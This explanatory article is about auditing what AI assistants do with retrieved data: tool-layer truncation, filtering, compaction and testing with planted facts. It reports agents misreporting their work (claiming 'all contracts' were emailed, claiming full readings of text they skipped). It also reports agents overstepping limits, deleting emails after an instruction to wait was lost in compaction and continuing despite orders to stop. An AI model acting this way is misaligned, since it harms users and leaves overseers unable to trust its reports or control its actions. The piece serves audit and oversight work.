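# Auditing What AI Assistants Do with Retrieved Data

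## How retrieved data reaches an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a product that answers requests in ordinary language. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The model cannot open a company's files, query a database or load a web page by itself. Other software fetches the data, a step known as *retrieval*, and usually selects, shortens or reformats it before it reaches the model. The software between a source and the model is the *tool layer*, and any change it makes to the data is a *transformation*.

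An audit of this process uses records to establish what data the model received, how that data differed from the source, and what the assistant then told people and did. The assistant's actions matter more than they used to because many assistants now work as *agents*, which choose and carry out steps with tools. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable Agents* that such systems delete files, send messages and issue payments. If a row goes missing before the data reaches an agent, the agent can fail to make a payment or send an email.

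### An invented request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a purchasing manager asks an assistant to find the supplier contracts in the company's register that expire before 1 March 2027, and to email the contracts' owners, the employees responsible for them. The register is a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows, one per contract, and columns for the supplier, the expiry date, and the owner's name and email address. On the day of the request, 140 contracts match.

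The model cannot read the spreadsheet, but it can write a *tool call*, which is a request to run a program, giving the program's name and arguments. Here it requests a contract search with a cut-off of 1 March 2027. The *harness* receives the request and runs the program. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "harness" for all the code that executes between model calls, including the code that runs tools, formats their output and assembles the next prompt. The program's output is called the *tool result*.

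Many assistants route such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched it in November 2024. In MCP, the assistant application is the *host* and the program in front of the register is a *server*. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers these calls, uses a weather lookup as its example. The call names the tool and passes "New York" as the location. The result is a few lines of text with the temperature and conditions, plus a flag for whether the call failed. The contract search has the same form, but its result contains rows instead of the weather.

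The harness then puts the tool result into the *context*, which is the text and images the model receives for one call. The context contains all the register data available to the model. The model then runs again and may call another tool. InfoQ (2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The agent appends each tool call and the model's reasoning to the original prompt, then sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a closing message for the user.

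The prompt keeps growing, but every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text for one call, counting both input and output. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. Some text therefore has to be left out, and in practice the developers of the tools and the harness make much of that decision in advance.

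In the example, the search tool returns at most 100 rows per call, so its result contains 100 of the 140 matching contracts. The harness limits the length of any tool result and keeps only the first 60 of those rows. The model writes 60 email calls, one per contract. The mail system accepts 58 and rejects two because the addresses no longer exist. The assistant then tells the manager that it has emailed the owners of all contracts expiring before 1 March.

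One execution of a task is a *run*, and its log is a *trace*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Similarly, the manager's assistant gave an answer about "all contracts", but its actions involved 58 emails.

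A slightly more elaborate assistant might delegate the emailing to a *subagent*, a second agent with its own context that does part of a task and reports back. The subagent's context would contain a list of 60 contracts and an instruction to email their owners. It would not show that the list came from a longer one unless the main agent included that information.

### Four versions of the data

By the end of the run there are four versions of the contract data, and they disagree.

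| Version | In the contract example | Who is in a position to record it |
|---|---|---|
| What the source held | 140 matching contracts among 10,000 rows | The register's owner, if the register keeps old versions |
| What the tool returned | 100 contracts | The tool's operator and the host |
| What the model received | 60 contracts | The host, and the company that runs the model |
| What the user saw | A sentence about "all contracts" | The host |

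An audit has to compare all four. In most products the user sees only the last, perhaps with a few links or a line naming the tool that ran. The manager can't tell from that sentence that 80 contracts are missing, and a colleague who checks the sent folder will find 58 emails with nothing wrong in them.

Comparing neighbouring versions shows that the search tool dropped 40 rows and the harness dropped another 40. The agent needs to request the tool's second page of results to fix the first loss, while the harness needs a higher limit or a way to deliver long results in pieces to fix the second. The comparison also helps in judging the model. Suppose the tool ended its result with a notice that it was showing 100 of 140 matches. The manager reads the same false sentence whether or not that notice reached the context. If it did, the assistant's "all" contradicted information the model had.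 If the harness cut the notice along with the last 40 rows, nothing in the context contradicted the claim.

The first row of the table is easy to lose because registers change. An auditor who opens this one three weeks later may find renewed contracts, corrected dates and new owners. Unless someone kept a copy or the register stores its own history, the auditor has nothing to compare the tool result with.

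Gaps between the versions are often deliberate. Anthropic describes a method in which the agent writes a short program to filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet so that only five rows enter the context. This reduces cost and improves reliability. Copying the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one system to another through the model can add 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and models make more copying mistakes with long documents. Filtering is usually the better design, but it means that code the model has just written determines what the model can see.

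The same article describes a privacy measure in which the harness replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the data reaches the model, then restores the real values when it sends the next tool call. With the contract register, the context would show a placeholder for each owner, and the model's email calls would contain the same placeholders. The real addresses would go from the register to the mail system without passing through the model. If the lookup table mixed up two owners' addresses, the context and the model's output would both still look correct. An auditor therefore needs both the tool call the model wrote and the one the harness sent.

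The user's screen can also show more data than the model received. OpenAI's *Reference* for developers of ChatGPT apps divides a tool result into parts. Two of them go to both the model and the app's on-screen component, and only these two appear in the conversation transcript. A third, labelled `_meta`, goes only to the component, so that an app can fill its display without exposing the data to the model. An app built this way could show a manager a table of 100 contracts while giving the model only 60, and a manager who checked the table would wrongly conclude that the model had received them all. A later version of OpenAI's documentation describes the component's copy as preserving the full result, including the hidden part, which makes the display a more complete record of the tool result than the transcript is.

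Documentation is a poor substitute for a record of the context itself. In *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed to the model*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer had understood from the official documentation that the model would receive both fields. When the developer built a tool that returned both, only one appeared to have any effect. This is one person's impression of a product that changes often, but an auditor can resolve such a discrepancy only by capturing what went into the model call.

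MCP does not close the gap, and its designers did not intend it to. The standard allows tool results to carry labels that mark content as meant for the user, the assistant or both. The overview published by the Model Context Protocol project states that MCP "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs or manage the provided context". A complete log of MCP traffic would therefore contain the second version of the contract data, but an auditor could not use it to establish the third with certainty. The operator of the search tool cannot supply the missing information either, because under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers receive only the information they need, and the full conversation history stays with the host.

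The host, including the harness inside it, is the only party that handles the tool result, builds the context and controls the screen. Shah and Kathrotia therefore describe the harness as the place where audit evidence is produced or lost. The MCP standard recommends that client software log tool use for auditing, show tool inputs to the user before sending them, and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. It uses "should" for these recommendations, a weaker term than the "must" it uses for requirements such as a server's duty to validate inputs. An assistant that followed the advice would have shown the manager 60 draft emails before sending them, and a manager who expected more than a hundred might have stopped the process then.

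Besides comparing the four versions, an auditor wants to follow a single item through them. *Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it. For one email in the example, it would lead from the message back to a row in the context, then to the tool result, and finally to the register as it stood at the time of the search. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of this field, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a trace as the recorded items of a run and provenance as the relations among them. They also warn that a tool result linked to a decision may have influenced it without justifying it. For example, if someone had typed "urgent, notify owner" into the supplier column of a contract that runs until 2029, the phrase might well prompt an email, but it would not be evidence that the contract was about to expire.

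### Auditability, observability and accountability

A system is *auditable* if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish what it did and whether that was allowed. *Observability*, a related idea in software engineering, means being able to see events as a system runs. Observability tools for agents collect prompts, tool calls, model responses and errors, mainly to help developers find faults.

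In the contract example, a dashboard might correctly report that the search succeeded in under a second and that 60 email calls followed, two of them with errors. It would not reveal the missing 80 contracts, because it lists events but not their contents. Nian and colleagues describe the same failure in a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. They set out five conditions that evidence must meet before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. *LEDGER* (2026), a proposal for tracing agents' claims to their evidence, treats observability tools as a capture layer and adds a review layer above them, which organizes the captured records so that a person can trace a reported result to whatever supports it.

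Nian and colleagues define *accountability* as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, then drafts and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed something it should not have. They judge that in most deployed agent systems, nobody could say with confidence what happened, whether it broke a rule or who was responsible. This is more an informed opinion than a measurement. Their scan of existing software covers six open-source projects and no commercial products, and it looks for security weaknesses as a stand-in for poor auditability.

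Even good evidence doesn't fully settle who is responsible for a failure. In the contract example, the tool's operator chose the 100-row limit, the harness's developer chose the cap, and somebody at the company allowed the assistant to send emails without review. Records can show that 40 rows were lost at each of two points. Whether the operator should have made the limit more obvious, or the company should have tested for it, depends on contracts, law and reasonable expectations. Shah and Kathrotia also distinguish tracing a technical failure to a step from allocating legal or organisational responsibility for it.

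### The limit of the records

An audit of this kind can establish what the model received and what it did, but not how it reached its decision internally. If the context had contained 60 contracts and the model had written only 59 emails, an auditor could see from the trace that the sixtieth row was present and that no email call followed, but could not tell why.

Asking a model how it used retrieved data does not reveal the computation behind its answer, because the reply is more output. Many models write out reasoning before they act. That text belongs in the trace, but Wang and colleagues class it as model output, not as an observation of the underlying computation. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on stored information it never mentions. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, harness code writes the audit records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.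 Nian and colleagues propose auditing tool calls, file operations, approvals and similar actions, but not the model's internal states.

Experiments can show a little more than logs. An investigator can run the same model call again with one row removed or altered and see whether the email still goes out. Wang and colleagues note that claims about what an action depended on need this sort of test, or another method that tracks influence, because a log records only the sequence of events. Model outputs vary between runs, so a single repetition proves little. Even a well-repeated test shows only that the row made a difference, without explaining the mechanism. The manager doesn't need such an experiment for the 80 missing contracts, because their rows never reached the model.

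## Finding out what each tool does to the data

Two limits removed 80 contracts from the manager's list, and an auditor could find both by counting rows. Other transformations are harder to spot. The tool layer may turn a page into plain text, pick out passages that look relevant, or send the page to a second model and keep only its answer. One retrieval can involve several of these steps. For each step, an auditor needs to know what it can remove and whether it leaves a notice that the model or the user can read.

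### Converting pages and files to text

A web page arrives as HTML, code that mixes the text with instructions for displaying it. Fetch tools usually convert it to plain text or to Markdown, a simple format that keeps headings, lists and links. Many pages rely on JavaScript, small programs that load part of the text after the page opens. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a tool that developers can add to Claude, states that the tool does not support these pages.

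Agent Ecosystem Testing is an independent project that tests how AI products read web pages. Its *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a long tutorial for which the tool returned only a title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a menu. The instructions, which were in tabs for Python, Java and other languages, had not loaded. Claude identified the cause correctly in this case.

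Conversion can also leave too much in. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Raw* used a script to extract text directly from the tool result, without asking the model about it. One short HTML page produced 25,925 characters, 81% of them before the first heading, where the text was mostly menus, image links and product listings. The Markdown version had 6,024 characters, with the first heading after 314. The extra text pushes the useful text towards the end, which a size limit cuts first.

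Files go through similar changes. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the harness shrinks large images to fit the model's limits, so the model may miss fine detail in a big screenshot. The documentation doesn't mention notifying the model when this happens. The file-reading tool refuses Excel files and returns an error that suggests another method, such as a script. The agent then needs an extra step, but the error makes clear that the file was not read.

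### Splitting and ranking documents

A retrieval system often splits long documents into pieces called *chunks*, scores each one against the request, and passes on only the highest-scoring ones. This can leave out a passage that changes the meaning of another. If page 4 of a contract provides for automatic renewal and page 19 lets the supplier cancel that renewal, a search for "renewal terms" may return only page 4.

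Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Platform Comparisons* covers six products, including two that handle chunks in contrasting ways. The fetch tool in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, returned excerpts ranked by relevance and marked where it had left text out. It occasionally put the excerpts back together in the wrong order. Windsurf, another coding assistant, gives the agent an index of the chunks with short summaries, and the agent has to request each chunk separately. Its agents often read all of a document with fewer than about 14 chunks, skipped parts at around 35, and only sampled at 50 or more.

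Windsurf's agents often reported a full reading even when they had skipped chunks, but its design is easier to audit than Copilot's. A trace that includes the index and the requests shows which chunks the agent never opened. Copilot's marks show the model that text is missing, but not what the text was.

### Cutting at a size limit

The form of a notice matters, and Claude Code's notices vary by tool. By default, one file read returns at most 25,000 tokens. If a whole file exceeds that, the model gets the first part and a notice headed "PARTIAL view", with the amount received and instructions for reading more. The tool does not return a whole file over 256 KB, and the model instead gets an instruction to read a portion or search. When a successful command produces too much output, the model gets a preview and the path of a file with the rest. A search for file names stops at 100 results and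 adds a flag.

Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code reported "No files found" when the search program rejected a badly written pattern, even if the text was there. The model could not distinguish a failed search from one that found no matches. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) addresses one version of this problem in MCP by requiring a server to return an error for a resource that does not exist, because an empty list could also mean that the resource has no content.

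Developers who use Claude's web fetch tool can set a limit in tokens, and the tool cuts whatever exceeds it. With the limit at 5,000, Agent Ecosystem Testing received 17,186 characters, ending halfway through a web address. The page's menus used up the whole allowance, so none of the tutorial was returned. Anthropic's examples put 10 KB of web page at roughly 2,500 tokens, or about four characters per token. At that rate 5,000 tokens should come to around 20,000 characters, so the limit worked more or less as documented. The project treats 17,186 as a large overshoot, but it is comparing characters with tokens.

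More worryingly, with no limit set, the text of one page stopped mid-word after 20,696 characters, and the project found no default limit in the documentation. The tool can't simply be capping the returned text at that length, because the short HTML page had produced 25,925 characters. It may apply a limit earlier, for example to the HTML before conversion. A result that ends mid-word suggests a cut, and an auditor can easily search stored tool results for such endings. When Agent Ecosystem Testing asked Claude to describe what it had received, Claude attributed the missing text to JavaScript, which was also a cause, but did not mention the cut.

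Some tools cut the middle of a long result instead of the end. According to *Silent Tool Truncation* (tianpan.co, 2026), a technical blog post, OpenAI's Codex limits each tool result to 10 KiB or 256 lines, keeping the beginning and end with a marker between them. A list of contracts sorted by date that exceeded this limit would lose contracts from the middle of the date range. The post adds that a model fills the gap and answers, whereas an ordinary program crashes when its data is cut off.

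Tools can give better notices. The agent mode in version 2.0 of the database DuckDB adds "loud truncation footers" and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the result, according to ai.rud.is. DuckDB switches to this mode when it detects a coding agent, so an auditor who repeats the query by hand may see output in a different form from the agent's.

### Letting a second model read the page

For most web pages, Claude Code's main model writes a question about the page, a separate model call processes the full text, and the main model receives only the answer. Anthropic warns users that Claude's reply can leave out anything on the page that the question didn't cover. If the manager wants to know whether a supplier's terms are still acceptable and the agent's question covers only the notice period, the reply could omit a new clause on price increases.

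Users of Claude Code's terminal version can press Ctrl+O to see the question and the answer, which is more than many products show, but an auditor still needs the page to judge whether the answer was right. In newer versions, a built-in subagent often does the fetching, by default using a model from Anthropic's Haiku series. When it does, one line of the terminal display shows only the size of what came back, such as 87 bytes. Claude Code can run a customer's scripts, called *hooks*, before and after each fetch, including the subagent's. A company could use a hook to save a copy of every page when it is read.

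Mikhail Shilkov's *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) examines an earlier version, which converted the page to Markdown, cut it at 100 KB, and gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku with instructions to answer concisely and quote no more than 125 characters at a time. Anthropic may well have changed these details since. Under the 125-character limit, a 300-character contract clause could reach the main model only in paraphrase or in pieces, so an auditor who searched the page for the assistant's wording might find no match even if the answer was faithful.

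Shilkov guesses that the design saves money, limits copyright problems, and makes it harder for instructions hidden in a page to take over the main agent. These are good reasons to accept some loss. However, according to *Agent platform comparisons*, pages under 100,000 characters that trusted sites serve as Markdown bypass the summarising model. The same tool can therefore return one page whole and only a short answer from the next, so a test on the first would be misleading about the second.

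Negative answers need particular care. "The page does not mention price increases" can mean that the page has no such clause, that the text was cut off before the clause, or that the second model missed it. The main model receives the same sentence in all three cases.

### Filtering by code

An agent can also write a program that selects the data, as in Anthropic's example of the 10,000-row spreadsheet. Anthropic explains that, by default, intermediate results stay where the program runs, and only what the program prints or returns reaches the model. The same article reports a 98.7% cut in token use, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, from loading tool definitions (descriptions of the available tools) as needed instead of all at once. That figure doesn't measure how much retrieved data a filter removes.

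In February 2026, Anthropic extended the approach to the web with search and fetch tools for which Claude writes and runs code to filter the results before they reach the context (*Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, 2026). Anthropic says developers can turn the filter off by restricting the tool to direct calls. An auditor can therefore fetch the same page with and without the filter and compare the results.

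Suppose the manager now attaches the contract register as an Excel file and asks which contracts expire in the week of 4 January 2027. Seven do. The agent writes a short script in Python, using pandas, a common library for working with tables:

```python
import pandas as pd
rows = pd.read_excel("contracts.xlsx")
rows["expiry"] = pd.to_datetime(rows["expiry"], errors="coerce")
due = rows[rows["expiry"].between("2027-01-04", "2027-01-10")]
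print(due)
```

The third line converts the expiry column to dates. Most entries look like 2027-01-05, but the Paris office typed 360 of them in French, as in "5 janv. 2027", and pandas cannot read those. The setting `errors="coerce"` makes pandas replace an unreadable date with a blank instead of stopping with an error. The next line keeps only rows with an expiry date between two given dates, so it drops all 360 rows with blanks. Two of those rows are contracts that expire that week, so the script prints only five of the seven.

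The trace looks normal. It contains a sensible script, a success code, and five rows with dates in the right week. The assistant reports five contracts, matching the rows in its context. An auditor who checked the answer against the tool result would find every statement correct.

Counting the rows reveals the fault. Of the 10,000 rows that went in, the date conversion rejected 360 and five came out. The remaining 9,635 had readable dates outside the week. Without the count of rejected rows, the result would look like that of any filter for a single week.

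The rejected rows were only 3.6% of the register but held two of the seven contracts, or 29%. If the unreadable dates had been spread at random, the expected loss would have been about a quarter of one contract. Bad values tend to cluster, as they did here in one office. A low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that the answer is nearly right, and somebody has to read the 360 rejected rows.

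Counting also misses values that a program reads wrongly. If an office types 05/01/2027 for 5 January and the script reads it as 1 May, the script counts the row as readable and outside the week. The auditor also can't tell from the totals that the script never opened a second sheet, unless the register's owner provides a row count to compare with the first figure.

### Is code easier to audit than a summary?

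In one respect, a script is clearly easier to audit than a second model's summary. Anyone who knows pandas can read the script's third line, then rerun it on a saved copy of the data with a counter added to see how many dates it turned into blanks. A summary has no equivalent line to inspect. The second model's question and instructions may be on record, but they don't show why it mentioned one clause and skipped another, and a rerun may produce a different selection.

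This advantage depends on having a record of the script and of the input as it was during the run. A trace that holds only the printed rows contains neither. Fetching a web page again later may not reproduce the input the filter worked on, because the page can change within hours and Anthropic's fetch tool may return a stored copy that is older than the live page.

Somebody must also read the code. Agents write new scripts for each task, and each one needs its own review. Anthropic suggests that agents save working code as functions for later use. This gives reviewers fixed code to test, but any mistake in a function recurs in every run that calls it.

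Even a careful reader can miss the fault, because the script above works when all the dates in a register are in one format and fails only when the formats are mixed. Some scripts also send each row to a language model for a judgement, which introduces the same difficulties as a summary, even though the program looks exact.

Code also works best on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a contract expires in a given week. If the manager asks for contracts with unusual exit terms, a script might search for "terminate" and drop a contract that uses "cancel". An auditor could see exactly what the script did, but a second model reading each contract might have given a better answer. For dates, amounts and names, though, code that counts the rows it rejects is the better choice.

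### Replacing personal data with placeholders

Placeholders are meant to hide values from the model, but they also hide some useful information. A model given a placeholder instead of an email address can't detect that the address has a typo or belongs to a former employee's company. It can determine that two contracts have the same owner only if the harness uses the same placeholder for that owner each time.

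The model can usually recognise a placeholder, so this transformation is easier to notice than most, but its errors are less obvious. The harness has to detect personal data before replacing it, and it might miss a phone number in an unusual format or mistake a ten-digit contract number for a phone number. The first error exposes personal data to the model, and the second hides a fact the manager asked for. A test file with invented phone numbers and contract numbers would show both errors.

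### Addressing content to the user or the model

The spreadsheet tool's developer might want to send a warning about the 360 rejected rows and use MCP's `audience` label to mark who should get it. According to the Model Context Protocol page on tools, every type of content in a tool result can carry this label, and an example in an earlier version of the protocol marks an image as meant only for the user. But the standard describes these labels as hints. A client, the part of the host that talks to the server, can filter by them or ignore them, so the label doesn't guarantee who receives the content.

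Clients also differ in which parts of a result they pass on. An MCP tool can return text in a field named `content` and data in another named `structuredContent`. *MCP tool results · field-visibility survey* takes a result with the same 250 or so rows in both fields and sorts clients by what the model receives:

| What the model receives | Examples |
|---|---|
| The text only | Google's Gemini CLI; the Python version of Microsoft's Agent Framework |
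| The structured data, with the text dropped | OpenAI's Codex; Microsoft's VS Code |
| Both | Google's Agent Development Kit for Python; the .NET version of Microsoft's Agent Framework |

Google and Microsoft each appear in more than one row of the table, so knowing the vendor is not enough to know how a tool handles data. MCP recommends that tools repeat structured data as text, and when they do, their data rows will reach the model whether the client passes on the text or the structured field. A warning in the text field alone would reach the model in Gemini CLI but not in Codex, so it is safest to put the count of rejected rows in both fields.

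An assistant can also drop data meant for the user. In *MCP Apps*, a post on the forum of the coding assistant Cursor, a developer reports sending large datasets in the `_meta` field, which is hidden from the model and meant only for the on-screen component. Claude Desktop delivered the data, but Cursor version 3.27.12 dropped the field, so the component could not show its views. The only workaround the developer found in Cursor was a second tool that the model could see, which defeated the purpose of hiding the data.

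### Web tools from four companies

The web tools of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft differ as much in what a developer can inspect as in what they do to a page. This comparison draws on Agent Ecosystem Testing, whose results describe the versions it tested:

| Tool | How a page reaches the model | What the developer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API web fetch | The tool puts the converted text into the context; filtering by code is optional | The raw tool result |
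| Gemini API URL context | Google's system takes a stored copy, or fetches the page if it has none, before the model starts | A status for each address and a token count |
| OpenAI web search | Depending on the interface, the model can search, open pages and look for text within them | The search calls, but not the text in the context |
| GitHub Copilot | A fetch tool returns ranked excerpts, or the agent downloads the raw page with another program | Tool names, intermittently, in error messages |

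Of the six products in the comparison, only Claude's API included the raw tool result in its response. With the others, a tester has to infer what the tool returned from the answer or from indirect signs such as token counts.

The tools did not always behave as documented. In OpenAI's tool, developers can set the amount of search context to low, medium or high, but the number of sources was 12 at every setting. The setting may still have changed the amount of text per source. PDF files failed in Google's tool, although its documentation lists them as supported. The project found no public documentation of how Copilot fetches web pages.

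A dashboard that counts failed requests would also miss some errors. When a page fails to load, Google's tool still completes the request and records the failure in the status field, while Claude's API returns a success code and puts the error inside the response.

### Testing with planted facts

Because documentation is incomplete and products change, an auditor has to test the tools in use. The usual method is to plant known facts in a page or file, ask a question that needs them, and check which ones reach the assistant. Dachary Carey's *Designing an agent reading test* (2026) describes a public test of this kind with ten tasks and 20 points. Sixteen points depend on *canary tokens*, which are unique strings hidden in the test pages, and four depend on a person's judgement of the answers.

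Carey first asked agents how well they had read, but they gave themselves inflated scores, and each improvement to the questions exposed another source of error. Agents that recognised a test also worked harder than usual, for example by retrying a failed fetch. In the final version, the agent does an ordinary reading task, a form checks its answers for the strings, and a person compares the rest with the source.

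Other tests support not relying on self-reports. In two runs, Claude estimated the length of the same fetched page at 13,700 and 14,200 characters, but the measured length was 25,925. Agent Ecosystem Testing concluded that models' reports in Cursor are unreliable for detecting cuts. When it asked Windsurf's agents to write out what they had read, some struggled to reproduce text they claimed to have seen.

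A workable procedure for a company's own tools has six steps:

1. Make a test page or file with invented facts that no model could guess or remember. Put them at regular intervals from beginning to end, and also in tables, behind tabs, in images and in text that a script inserts.
2. Store it where the company can log requests. Arcjet's *Can AI assistants actually read your documentation* describes a program that runs its own server and captures the assistant's requests, which shows whether the assistant fetched the page at all.
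3. Give the assistant a normal task that needs the facts, with no mention of a test.
4. Save the source, the tool result, the context if the host can record it, and the answer.
5. Search each of them for the planted facts with a program, and have a person check paraphrases.
6. Repeat the task several times, since some products choose a different model or fetch method from one request to the next.

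The pattern of missing facts usually points to a cause:

| What is missing | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Everything after a certain point | A size limit |
| The middle of the document | A limit that keeps the beginning and end |
| Scattered passages, while later ones arrive | Ranking by relevance |
| Text behind tabs or inserted by scripts | Conversion without JavaScript |
| Facts that the agent's question did not cover | A second model, or a filter |
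| Facts present in the context but absent from the answer | The assistant's own selection |

These causes are starting points for an investigation, and two can overlap, as they did when Claude noticed the JavaScript but not the cut. Results from one assistant don't carry over to another. Arcjet found that tools differ considerably in how they handle a page, and that some assistants run its scripts and strip out hidden elements.

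For the contract register, the auditor would copy the spreadsheet and add a dozen invented contracts, all expiring in the week of 4 January. Each date would be written differently, such as in French, with the day first, with a stray space, or as text instead of a date. One contract would go in the last row and another on a second sheet. If the assistant returned eight of the twelve, the auditor could use the missing four to identify which formats or locations the script mishandled, including the day-first dates that the row count could not catch. The agent may write a different script next time, so every real request still needs a count of rejected rows.

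## Checking what survives summaries, memory and handovers

Planted facts and row counts can show what reached the context when the agent first read a source. On a long task, the agent may then work for hours while the harness keeps rewriting that context. The harness shortens old text, saves parts of it as memory for later runs, hands work to subagents, and sometimes rewinds to an earlier point. Each step can lose data, as a size limit or a page summary can. It can also lose the user's instructions, which is often worse. A missing row leaves one contract owner without an email, but if the instruction "show me the drafts first" is lost, the agent can send 140 emails that nobody has checked.

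### Comparing a summary with the conversation it replaces

*Compaction* replaces older parts of the context with a shorter version when the conversation nears the limit of the context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. When the conversation fills around 90–95% of the window, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work so far, discards the conversation, and starts a new context from the summary.

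Suppose the manager asks the agent to read the 140 expiring contracts one at a time and draft an email to each owner. The agent must get the manager's approval of the drafts before sending anything, and must leave out Halden, a supplier that the company is suing. The context fills up after 85 contracts, and the model writes: "Goal: email the owners of contracts expiring before 1 March 2027. Contracts 1 to 85 done, drafts saved in a file. Next: contract 86."

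The agent can carry on from that summary without any error. An auditor who has the old conversation can set the two side by side:

| In the old conversation | In the summary | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| 85 contract numbers | "Contracts 1 to 85", with a file | A program matches the numbers |
| Three contracts that failed to open | "Done" | A program compares the count with the errors in the trace |
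| Send nothing before approval | Missing | A person or a model compares the meaning |
| Leave out Halden | Missing | A program searches for the name, then a person reads the passage |

Shah and Kathrotia similarly use a program to match identifiers exactly and a model call to check instructions, which a summary may rephrase. Both checks need the original conversation. Salle and colleagues tried saving it to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. This didn't improve task scores, and one model did worse, but an auditor can keep a copy where the agent never sees it.

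### An inbox, and 100 repetitions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails in bulk and continued despite her typed orders to stop, until she ran to the computer it was running on. Yue explained in posts quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026) that the same request had worked on a small test inbox. She said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

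Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to go from the test inbox to the real one. The test was too short to reach compaction, so its success was not evidence of how the agent would behave after compaction. Yue herself blamed compaction, but she left some room for another cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a post in which she says she deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and wonders whether she missed one. Reading the compaction summary would show whether it included her own instruction.

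In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar request 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user had told it not to act yet. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, then prompted the agent to resume. The agent deleted emails in none of the sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards.

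The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). Losing the instruction made deletions more likely, but most agents that lost it still deleted nothing, so counting deletions alone would miss most of the losses.

Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions probably continued in part because some summaries had also changed the goal. In one, a request to suggest deletions had become a task to delete promotional emails and spam. An auditor should therefore check both the goal and the list of conditions in the summary against the original request.

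### How many instructions survive

Wang and colleagues then measured the loss more broadly. They define a *side constraint* as an instruction that governs how the agent carries out a task without changing the task's goal. They wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each into 50 long conversations in each of three settings (ordinary chat, tool use and web research), giving 750 cases per setting. GPT-5.4 judged whether each constraint was still present after compaction.

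On average, 17% survived, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on longer conversations, kept 98% in its best condition and 6.7% in its worst. Two methods that don't ask a model for a summary kept almost none. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes words that a small classifier scores as unimportant.

Conversation length had a large effect on retention. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% for conversations of 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew. Constraints near the end of a conversation generally survived more often than those at the start, but people tend to state their conditions first. Marking a constraint as important helped a little, raising one compactor's retention from 24.4% to 38.3%.

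Many of these conversations were artificial. To reach the required length in the chat and tool-use settings, the researchers joined separate conversations on similar topics, and they inserted the same 15 constraints into all of them. They also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of these.

Salle and colleagues got a much better figure from 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. Of 269 constraints that users had given, 81% were still in the next summary, or about 75% according to a second model acting as judge. These sessions came from Claude Code, with other models and a different compaction prompt, and many of the constraints described the very thing the agent was building. For someone who audits a current coding product, 81% is probably the better guide, but the average conceals a large difference between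 kinds of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Share lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

The manager's request for approval is an instruction about how to work, and Halden is something to leave alone. If losses at these rates were independent, both conditions would survive a single compaction only about 40% of the time.

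### Why task scores miss the loss

Salle and colleagues found that benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether a compaction method keeps the rules. Companies usually compare these scores when choosing a method.

In one study, several models worked through long tasks in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. In ProgramBench, one of the study's three benchmarks, the agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. During long tasks, compaction replaces earlier conversation with a summary, and a model judged which rules were missing from each one. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the models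 had been explicitly instructed to include constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before, so later summaries cannot recover a rule that has been dropped.

On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. All three models have successors, so an auditor should measure how many rules are missing from summaries by the model in use.

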